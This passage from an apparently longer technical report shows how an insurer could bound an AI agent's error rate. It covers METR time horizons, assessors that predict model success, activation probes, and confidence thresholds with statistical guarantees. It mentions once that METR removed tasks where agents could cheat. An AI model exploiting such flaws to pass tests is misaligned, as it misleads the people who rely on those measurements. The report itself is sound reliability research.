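Here t is the human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) shows in a March analysis of its modelling choices:

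horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026) in January, thinks many people overstate how precise these measurements are. The task set METR (2026) released that month had 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the times for the other 26 were estimated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

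METR added longer tasks for the November report, but errors in the human times still matter. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

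### From 50% to 99%

The insurer can't use an agent that gets half its claims wrong. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which is less than a fifth as long.

Suppose that the 80% horizon of a model with a 27-hour horizon is also a fifth of its 50% horizon, or 5.4 hours. Then

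(1/4)^(1/β) = 1/5, so β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86

and the 99% horizon is

27 hours × (1/99)^(1/β) ≈ 27 hours / 207 ≈ 8 minutes

At the 0.1% error limit that the insurer set for its assistant, the same curve gives about 32 seconds.

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. It says measuring them would take many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. The results would also depend much more on broken tasks and on the choice of method. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow in a similar way to the others. If they also double every 3.6 months, an 8-minute horizon would become an hour in less than a year.

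The choice of curve alone makes a large difference. METR's March analysis tried several alternatives. The table applies four of the curves to the example, each passing through 50% at 27 hours and 80% at 5.4 hours.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic | 8 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Logistic, with success capped at 99.5% | 4 minutes | none |
| Weibull, from the statistics of survival times | 4 minutes | 9 seconds |
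| Cauchy, which allows many failures on very short tasks | under a billionth of a second | shorter still |

The cap comes from research suggesting that people fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks, though METR's analyst didn't consider the exact figure carefully. The capped and Weibull curves predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual logistic curve. METR's data therefore can't be used to determine whether the 99% horizon in this example is 4 minutes or 8, or whether a 99.9% horizon exists. The absurd Cauchy result shows that the calculation extrapolates far beyond the data.

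### Failures on short tasks

Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them. METR's analyst counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes and refitted the curve. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, because the curve became steeper without the failures on short tasks. By the formula above, the 99% horizon would rise from under half a minute to about four minutes.

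The insurer could test the agent directly on claims inside its time limit instead of relying on a curve, but repeated attempts at one claim wouldn't count as separate tests. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent. For a 0.1% error limit, the 2,995 clean tests would therefore have to be on different short claims, about 13 times as many as the tasks in METR's January set.

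Mistakes in the tests also matter more at high success rates. When METR revised its tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the instructions were confusing, the agent could cheat, or the scoring was wrong. If three broken tasks remained among the 228 and every agent failed them, they would add 1.3 percentage points to the failure rate. That would hardly affect a 50% horizon, but it is more than the 1% failure rate that a 99% horizon allows.

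Even with enough good tests, a time limit may not separate safe tasks from risky ones. METR assumed a steady relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a curve that can bend, and found that tasks get harder for AI as human time increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. The 4-minute and 8-minute limits in the table both fall in this range. If claims followed the same pattern, an insurer that cut its limit from 25 minutes to 5 would exclude many claims from its envelope without making the remaining ones much safer.

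Their analysis covers the tasks METR used before November, all related to software. The relationship may be weaker for other kinds of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, in which human time was a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

### Work that a program can't mark

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid work, because each is self-contained and has clear instructions and an automatic test of success. The people it times also lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours.

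For the November report, METR added some tasks that require judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

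The kind of work can matter as much as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's figures for agents working on its research. The agents completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). An insurer might find that its agent handles storm damage claims better than lost jewellery claims, even though the storm damage claims take a person longer.

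Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used company data of this kind to estimate 80% horizons on real work. For matching models, estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times longer than his for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR figures from a separate index of model capability. Critics have also objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. But even a much smaller gap would make a horizon from software tests a poor basis for a limit on insurance claims. The insurer would have to time its own handlers and test the agent on its own claims.

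### When attempts differ

Rabanser and colleagues (2026) consider four aspects of an agent's reliability: its consistency, its robustness, and the predictability and severity of its failures. A time horizon is based only on the share of attempts that succeed, so it can hide differences in all four. Suppose two agents each settle 99% of an insurer's claims correctly. One always underpays by £20 when a claim has two invoices. The other occasionally sends £5,000 to the wrong person, for no apparent reason. Their success rates are the same, but the insurer could fix the first agent's error with a simple rule.

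In METR's tests of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, about two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it never completed.

In an Anthropic study, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether this balance changes as tasks get longer. They divided a model's error into two parts:

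error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Variance divided by total error is called the "incoherence" of the errors. Suppose an agent scores 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. If it fails every time, the error is all bias and the incoherence is 0. If it succeeds on 90% of attempts, the average squared error is 0.1, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so the incoherence is 90%.

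The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3, which were leading reasoning models in the summer of 2025, on multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests. On every task and for every model, errors became more incoherent as the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made fewer errors, but their errors weren't consistently more coherent. On hard tasks, their errors were as incoherent as those of smaller models, or more so.

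This is compatible with the mostly uniform results in METR's data, because incoherence can increase with task length without becoming the main source of error. It also gives the insurer a reason besides the error rate to keep tasks short. A larger share of the errors on short tasks should be repeatable, so testers have a better chance of finding and correcting them. A correct result on a long task is also weaker evidence that the agent would handle the same claim correctly again.

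Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts made errors less incoherent, but warn that this may be impractical when an agent's actions are irreversible. The insurer could avoid part of this problem by having the agent work out each settlement five times before anyone sends the money.

### Estimating the length in advance

To use a time limit, the insurer has to estimate how long a claim would take a person before anyone starts work on it. When METR compared its researchers' advance estimates with the times people took, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

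Suppose the limit is 8 minutes and staff overestimate and underestimate task times equally often. A claim they estimate at 2 minutes then has about a 10% chance of taking more than 8. To reduce that chance to 1%, the insurer would have to accept only claims estimated at about 40 seconds or less, assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the distribution METR's analyst used. Staff could easily need longer than that to read a claim closely enough to estimate it, and an experienced handler might be able to settle the claim in the same time.

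The insurer could avoid individual estimates by timing its staff on past claims and using the average time for each type. It would then be defining the envelope by input features, and the averages would hide unusual cases. A claim for a broken window normally takes five minutes, but it could take an afternoon if the invoice turns out to be forged.

The agent may discover such a complication only after it has started. It would then have to recognise that the claim is outside its envelope and pass it to a person. Limiting the agent's running time wouldn't be a reliable substitute, because agents work at different speeds from people and can make a wrong payment in seconds. The insurer could let the agent prepare the payment but not send it until a separate check confirms that the claim is still simple.

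## Predicting from the question whether a model will succeed

The insurer can train an assessor, a separate model that predicts from the question whether a language model will answer correctly, so it doesn't have to rely on staff to estimate which questions are risky. The insurer would put several thousand past questions to its assistant, have experts mark the answers, and train the assessor to predict the marks from the questions. Each new question would then go to the assessor first, and a human adviser would handle those with a low predicted chance of success.

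Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) created *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for pairs of language models and assessors, which predict whether the model will answer correctly. They compare two automated driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night, while the other performs better on average but fails at random. They consider the first safer because a person can take over at night. In their benchmark, assessors cannot use the language model's answer. This prevents a persuasive wrong answer from influencing the prediction, and avoids running the model on questions it will predictably get wrong.

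### From predictions to an envelope

Suppose an assessor rates how likely the insurer's assistant is to answer each of ten questions correctly, and the assistant then gets seven right. The table lists the questions from highest predicted chance of success to lowest. The last column gives the error rate if the assistant answers only the question in that row and the ones above it.

| Question | Predicted chance of success | Answer | Error rate down to this row |
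| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 97% | right | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | right | 0% |
| 3 | 92% | wrong | 33% |
| 4 | 90% | right | 25% |
| 5 | 85% | right | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | right | 17% |
| 7 | 70% | right | 14% |
| 8 | 60% | wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 50% | right | 22% |
| 10 | 30% | wrong | 30% |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots the assistant's accuracy on the questions it answers against the share it rejects. Here the curve starts at 70% with no rejections. It rises to 86% when the assistant rejects the bottom three questions, falls to 67% when it rejects seven, and reaches 100% when it rejects eight.

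Pacchiardi and colleagues define the "predictably valid region" as the largest share of questions a model can answer within a given error tolerance. At a tolerance of 20%, the assistant can answer the top seven questions, so the region is 70%. At 10%, the confident mistake on question 3 limits it to the top two, so the region shrinks to 20%. The region is the coverage the insurer could offer at a given error tolerance.

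Two right answers are very weak evidence, though. By the formula for clean tests, the upper limit on the error rate is still 78%. The insurer would also need fresh questions to test a cut-off chosen this way.

The usual measure of an assessor's ranking is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the assessor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. The seven right answers and three wrong ones in the table make 21 pairs, and the assessor orders 15 correctly, so its AUROC is 15/21, or 0.71. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

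### Predictions from the wording of a question

PredictaBoard contains results for 41 language models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on 11,383 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam collection. The researchers trained 12 assessors for each model, making 492 model-assessor pairs. Each assessor combined one of four ways of turning a question's text into numbers with one of three standard classifiers. The researchers trained the assessors on one part of MMLU-Pro, then tested them on another part and on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a different collection. They had BIG-Bench Hard results for every model except the GPT-4o versions.

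Most of the assessors did little better than chance on MMLU-Pro, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. The best model-assessor pairs had a fairly large region at a tolerance of 20%, but this wasn't difficult because the most accurate model already got 75% of the questions right. The region shrank sharply at 10%, and below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. The ranking of the pairs changed with the tolerance, so the best pair at 20% may not be the best at 5%.

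A simple calculation shows why the region collapses. Suppose a model gets 75% of questions right, and its assessor has an AUROC of 0.7. The assessor's scores for right and wrong answers are assumed to follow two bell curves of the same width, with the curve for right answers centered at a higher score.

| Error tolerance | Share the model can answer |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 82% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 3% |
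| 1% | about 1 in 75,000 |

The two curves overlap so much that the model has to reject nearly everything to avoid most of its errors. A more accurate model would have fewer errors to avoid, and the leading models of 2026 are much more accurate than those in PredictaBoard. But the insurer's limit of 0.1% is much stricter than any tolerance the researchers tested.

Pacchiardi and colleagues examined the wrong predictions of one of their best pairs, which used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The five wrong answers with the highest predicted chance of success were all to short questions, many of which seemed straightforward. The five right answers with the lowest predicted chance were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. One was whether an appeals court would overturn the conviction of a Detroit drug store owner who took his cash receipts to Canada every week. GPT-4o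 answered it correctly, though the assessor had given it only a 35% chance.

The researchers conclude that the language model was at fault in these cases, since the assessor's estimates were reasonable. That may be fair, but it doesn't help the insurer, because an assessor that predicts success on short, simple questions will miss the same kind of error that the five-task study found at the easy end of its scales.

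The assessors did worse on BIG-Bench Hard, and different pairs performed best. An assessor trained on the wording of exam questions may learn that models tend to get chemistry questions wrong, which doesn't help if the new questions contain no chemistry. It might do better with a description of what each question requires.

### Scoring what a question demands

Lexin Zhou, who led the five-task study, took this approach with another group of researchers in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The paper presents 18 rubrics, or scoring guides, for what a question demands. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning or finding the relevant information in a text. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it.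 A 19th score records how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get a multiple-choice question right by chance.

Each rubric has levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, so nearly everyone can manage level 1, one person in 100 can manage level 3, and one in 10,000 can manage level 5. The same question can have different levels on different rubrics. In a well-known psychology test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. That question might score 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning. A question with ten simple additions scores higher for time than a question with one, but no higher for quantitative reasoning.

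GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, creating a collection called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". Five of the researchers scored a sample by hand and settled their larger disagreements in a meeting. GPT-4o's agreement with the resulting scores averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the collection and gave each one an ability score for every rubric. The score is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time, provided that no other demand of the question is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences. Like METR's 50% time horizon, an ability score is far from a safe limit. A 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical problem in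 the grade-school collection GSM8K requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 on these rubrics, yet the model got 9.5% of the collection wrong. Faulty answer keys probably explain some of these errors, but not all.

Zhou and colleagues note in their supplementary information that a model's fitted curve may not reach 100% success even where every demand is zero. They suggest treating the value at that point as a kind of base reliability. This value is extrapolated, because every question in the collection makes at least one demand.

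For each language model, the researchers trained an assessor on the 19 scores to predict whether the model would succeed on individual questions. The assessor was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the words in a question) and with a small Llama model trained on the full text.

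| Assessor uses | AUROC, familiar tasks | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, familiar tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand scores | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Full text (Llama) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.03 |

These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. When the researchers held back whole benchmarks from training, the AUROC of the demand-based assessor fell to 0.75, and the other two fell much further. The 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives the same averages for the demand-based assessor and adds that the drop on new benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, at 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the other models. Since today's leading models are reasoning models, 0.75 may be too high for them.

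An assessor is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual success rates. For example, if it gives 1,000 questions an 80% chance of success, the model should answer about 800 correctly. To measure calibration error, the researchers sorted the predictions into ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%, and found the gap between the average prediction and the actual success rate in each band. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more questions. An error of 0.01 means the predictions were off by one percentage point on average. The error rose to 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

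An assessor can rank questions well but be badly calibrated. Halving every prediction in the ten-question table would make the probabilities far too low but leave the AUROC at 0.71. Conversely, an assessor that gave all ten questions a 70% chance would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC would be 0.5 and the insurer couldn't use it to choose which ones to reject.

### Why good ranking doesn't bound errors

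AUROC depends heavily on the mix of questions. GPT-4o got 98.9% right on one ADeLe benchmark, about date arithmetic, and 27.2% on another, about chemistry. In a test with equal numbers of each, an assessor that could only tell dates from chemistry would have an AUROC of 0.88, the same as the demand-based assessor's score for GPT-4o on the whole collection. The demand-based assessor also works on benchmarks it has never seen, so it probably does more than recognise them. But the insurer's questions are all about household policies, so an assessor may be much worse at telling which ones the model will get right.

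Even on the right mix of questions, an AUROC doesn't determine the error rate among the questions the model answers. Suppose the insurer's assistant gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong, and consider two assessors.

The first predictor ranks 180 of the wrong answers below every right answer and the other 20 above every right answer, so its AUROC is 0.90. Rejecting the bottom 180 leaves 20 errors in 9,820 answers, or 0.2%. Rejecting more removes only right answers, which raises the error rate, so the insurer can't meet its 0.1% limit at any cut-off.

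The second assessor puts 2,000 right answers at the top and ranks everything else at random. Its AUROC is only 0.60, but the assistant can answer those 2,000 questions and about 80 more within the limit, a coverage of about 21%.

The difference is in the errors at the top of the ranking. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of right and wrong answers, while meeting a strict limit depends mostly on whether a few wrong answers receive the highest scores. If the assessor's scores followed the bell curves described earlier, the assistant could answer about 15% of its questions within the 0.1% limit with an AUROC of 0.84, and under 1% with 0.75. This calculation can be badly wrong when the scores don't follow those curves, as with the first of the two assessors.

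Good calibration isn't enough to meet the insurer's limit either, because a calibration error of one percentage point is ten times that limit. The bands are also too wide. For OpenAI's o1, 8,926 of the 16,108 predictions fell in the top band, from 90% to 100%. That band could look well calibrated as a whole even if the assessor couldn't tell questions with a 95% chance of success from those with a 99.9% chance.

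Grading also limits what such a test can show. Two language models graded the answers in ADeLe, and the researchers removed about 12% of the questions because the graders didn't clearly agree. They then checked 100 of the remaining grades by hand and found 98 correct. That accuracy is good enough for comparing assessors, but an insurer couldn't confirm an error rate of 0.1% if 2% of its grades were wrong.

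The insurer therefore has to measure the error rate directly on the questions the assessor accepts, using either about 3,000 clean tests or a method for choosing the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. A better assessor would increase coverage but can't replace those tests.

### Input features or human-judged difficulty?

Demand scores count as input features because the insurer can calculate them before its assistant runs. If a customer asks whether the house can stand empty for six weeks, the question might score high on finding a clause in a long policy and low on quantitative reasoning. The insurer could record the scores and write a rule that an auditor could check, such as "no question above level 2 on any rubric".

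The scores measure something closer to human-judged difficulty. People wrote the rubrics, and the levels refer to how many people could solve a question. The score for time is essentially human task time on a logarithmic scale. But nobody tested the questions on large samples of people to confirm the levels. The researchers based the scale partly on education statistics and say that future work could calibrate it properly. A demand score is therefore a language model's estimate of how difficult people would find one aspect of a question.

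The assessor learns which demands matter for a particular language model from that model's record, so it can treat a question as risky even when most people would find it easy. This gives it an advantage over a single rating from call-centre staff.

The assessor still can't separate questions with the same rubric scores. Kim and colleagues' juggling problem would probably get the same scores with the fraction 2/7, where one model's failures clustered, as with 3/7. The assessor would then have to accept both versions or reject both.

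The envelope also depends on which language model applies the rubrics. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3, the assessors predicted about as well. With a much smaller Llama model, agreement with the human scores fell from 0.86 to 0.74 and the predictions were moderately worse. In an assurance case, the insurer should probably list demand scores as input features and treat the exact version of the scoring model as part of the system.

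### Reading the model before it answers

An assessor can also use the language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a question. The envelope then depends on a signal from the model, but the model doesn't have to write anything first. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes, each a weighted sum of activations from the end of the prompt, with weights chosen to predict whether the answer will be right.

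On mathematics and coding questions, the probes' AUROC was above 0.7 in most settings and as high as 0.91. In nearly every setting, the probes did better than predictions based on the question's words or length. But for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on mathematics, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64 when the researchers raised the reasoning effort from low to high, while accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%.

Under the bell-curve assumption, the predictably valid region would be smaller at high effort, even though the model is more accurate there. At a tolerance of 5%, the model could answer about 55% of questions at low effort and about 47% at high effort. A small neural network that used the same activations had an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, which would raise the 47% to about 82%. The insurer might therefore gain more from improving the assessor than the assistant.

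Lugoloobi and colleagues also had data on how hard students found about 4,000 competition problems. Probes on the model's activations made predictions that correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with the students' results, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. Even so, the probes for the model's own success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did, and difficulty for the model and difficulty for people diverged as reasoning effort increased. The model wrote more on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so an insurer that treated a long chain of reasoning as a warning would reject many right answers.

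The researchers used their probes to choose between cheap and expensive models. On one mathematics benchmark, this matched the accuracy of the most expensive setting at about 70% lower cost. A wrong prediction matters less when choosing between models than in an envelope, because the question still goes to a model that may well answer it correctly. They also didn't test whether a probe trained on mathematics works on code, so we can't assume one would work on insurance questions. An insurer that rents its model through a supplier's interface usually can't see the activations a probe needs.

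*Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) uses only a model's activations on the text before the answer to forecast its activations while it writes the answer. The forecasts helped to predict the model's behaviour, though some of the gains were small, and the behaviours did not include whether an answer was correct.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies a model that passes text through the same layers several times. After the model had written 48 tokens of reasoning, but before it stated an answer, a probe on its activations predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the figure is uncertain, but it suggests that useful evidence can be available once the model has started work. The insurer's customers can wait a few seconds, so the insurer could let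 the assistant finish an answer before deciding whether to show it.

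## Letting a model answer only when its confidence signal is high

After the assistant writes an answer, the insurer can check the model's confidence signal and show the answer only if the signal is high enough. Statisticians call this selective prediction. The check can use the answer itself and whether the assistant would give the same answer again, unlike an assessor that sees only the question.

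### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to the tokens it writes. It works best when there are few possible answers. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. In free text, a model may divide its probability among "30 days", "thirty days" and "up to 30 days". Each wording then has a low probability, even if the model would always give a 30-day limit.

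The insurer could also ask the model how confident it is. This takes little compute, but training can distort the reply. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that people who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident even when it is uncertain.

A third signal is agreement between repeated answers. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulation, in which a model that lacks the knowledge to answer gives arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that different wordings of one answer count together, and then calculates

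H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i. (The full method also uses the probability of each answer.) Suppose the insurer asks five times how long a house may stand empty. If all five answers mean 30 days, H is 0. If three mean 30 days and two mean 60, H is 0.97, and if all five differ, it is 2.32.

Finally, the confidence signal can come from a probe that reads the model's activations. Lugoloobi and colleagues applied probes before the model answered, but the insurer could also train one on activations from the finished answer, if its supplier gave it access to them.

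Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, compared several signals on a task with only two possible answers. A model reads two texts and predicts which one most human annotators would prefer. The results for GPT-4-turbo were:

| Signal | Calibration error, chat answers | AUROC, chat answers | Calibration error, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token probability | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
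| Stated confidence | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Simulated annotators | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The first two signals were far too high on average, and stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right judgements from wrong ones. The last row is the researchers' own method. They prompt the model five times, each with five examples of one annotator's past choices, and average the resulting probabilities. Confidence is low if the five simulated annotators disagree.

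Semantic entropy was tested only with a small model, Mistral-7B, using 20 written chains of reasoning per comparison. Its AUROC was 0.57 on chat answers and 0.65 on summaries, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for simulated annotators. These results are weak evidence about its value for factual questions, because people can reasonably disagree about which of two texts is better.

### From a signal to an envelope

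A confidence score of 0.9 doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy. To use the score to define an operating envelope, the insurer needs a calibration set, which is a random sample of questions with answers that experts have marked. The insurer records the score for each answer, picks a threshold, and counts the errors among the answers that score above it.

Suppose the insurer marks 1,000 answers for a trial in which it will accept an error rate of 5%.

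| Threshold | Answers kept | Errors | Error rate | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 0.80 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 0.70 | 750 | 33 | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| none | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 11.7% |

If the insurer fixed the threshold at 0.90 before marking anything, it can use that row as it stands. The upper bound is the value of p that solves

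P(8 or fewer errors in 400 answers, if the error rate is p) = 0.05

which gives about 3.6%.

If a team chooses its threshold after seeing the error rates for several, it has to correct for having tried them all. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and searching through many bounds makes it more likely that the team picks one that is. The crudest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each bound has to hold with 99.75% confidence, and eight errors in 400 answers then give an upper bound of about 4.9% on the error rate.

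Jung and colleagues use a less wasteful method called fixed-sequence testing. The insurer tests the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest, and stops at the first one whose upper bound exceeds the limit. In the table, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 pass and 0.70 fails, so the insurer uses 0.80, which gives 60% coverage.

Each test can use the full 5% significance level without correction. The insurer can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The insurer can then claim the 5% error limit it set beforehand, but not the 4.4% in the row it ended up with.

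The first threshold tested is the strictest, and it can pass only if it keeps enough answers. If only 20 answers score above it, the upper bound on the error rate is 14% even when all 20 are right, and the procedure stops immediately. To meet the insurer's usual limit of 0.1%, this threshold would have to keep about 3,000 answers, all of them correct. If one answer in five scored that high, experts would have to mark about 15,000 answers.

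### How well the guarantee held

Jung and colleagues built a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judges each comparison first. If its confidence is below its threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 by the same rule. If GPT-4's confidence is also below its threshold, the system abstains. They set each model's threshold using only the calibration examples that the earlier models had passed on, and split the permitted 10% chance of missing the target equally among the three.

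They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different random splits into calibration and test data. They calibrated on 500 examples for the first two collections below and 392 for the third.

| Data | Target agreement with people | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot conversations (ChatArena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
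| Mixed test of AI judges (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The method met the target in at least 90% of runs, as designed. When GPT-4 judged every comparison, it agreed with people about 78% of the time on ChatArena and 63% on Auto-J, well short of both targets.

Simpler ways of choosing a threshold failed. When the researchers took GPT-4's confidence at face value and accepted anything above 0.85 on ChatArena, they met the target in 0.1% of runs. When they chose the loosest threshold whose measured error rate was under the limit, they met it in 54% of runs. An insurer would make the second mistake by picking 0.70 from the table above because 4.4% is less than 5%.

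The cases the system abstained on were also harder for people. On average, 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases it judged. The length of the two texts and the overlap in their wording made no significant difference.

The guarantee is that the model agrees with people, not that it is right. In one example, annotators unanimously preferred a long biography of Nikola Tesla to a one-line answer, and Mistral-7B agreed with them, although the biography refers to Tesla as "she" throughout. An insurer that calibrated on customers' ratings would get a guarantee about customer satisfaction. To get one about correctness, it would need experts to mark the answers against the policy wording.

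### Removing doubtful claims

When an answer is partly wrong, abstaining discards the correct parts too. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that deletes doubtful claims and shows the rest. It uses conformal prediction, which uses errors on past cases to bound the chance of error on the next one, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

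GPT-4 splits an answer into separate claims. The best of the scoring methods tested generates five more answers to the same question and scores each claim by how many of them contain it. Claims that score below a threshold are removed. Each answer in the calibration set is assigned the lowest threshold at which all its remaining claims are correct. With 99 calibration answers and a target of 90%, the 90th-lowest of these thresholds is used for new answers.

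If the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case every claim left in the new answer is correct.

This guarantee holds on average over calibration sets as well as questions, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Mohri and Hashimoto marked 50 answers for each of three datasets and calibrated on half of them at a time. The rate of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across splits. Fixed-sequence testing explicitly controls the risk of an unlucky calibration set, so it better suits an insurer that will calibrate once and rely on the result.

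For short biographies written by GPT-4, the filter raised the share of answers free of false claims from less than a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into Google, it raised the share from 78% to 93% by removing about a quarter of the claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto's method judges each claim separately, so in a chain of reasoning it can delete one step and keep a correct step after it that may no longer make sense. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning to address this problem.

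Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models that receive a reference text with the question, as the insurer's assistant does. At high targets, the filter often left little or nothing of the answer. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success under the usual measure. They propose that reports also include how many answers contain at least one claim after filtering, and how many contain enough to answer the question.

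Small models trained to check whether a text supports a claim did as well as language models asked to rate the claims, or better, with less than a hundredth of the computation. In one test, the reference text mattered more than the size of the model. Given the text, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote biographies of little-known people about as well as GPT-5.1.

Deleting claims causes a more serious problem for the insurer. Suppose the assistant writes that the policy covers burst pipes, and then that this cover ends once the house has been empty for 30 days. If the second claim scores too low and the filter deletes it, the remaining sentence is true on its own. But the insurer counts an answer as wrong if it leaves out an exclusion that applies, so the deletion turns a right answer into a wrong one. The insurer would do better to have the assistant withhold the whole answer whenever a claim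 about an exclusion scores too low.

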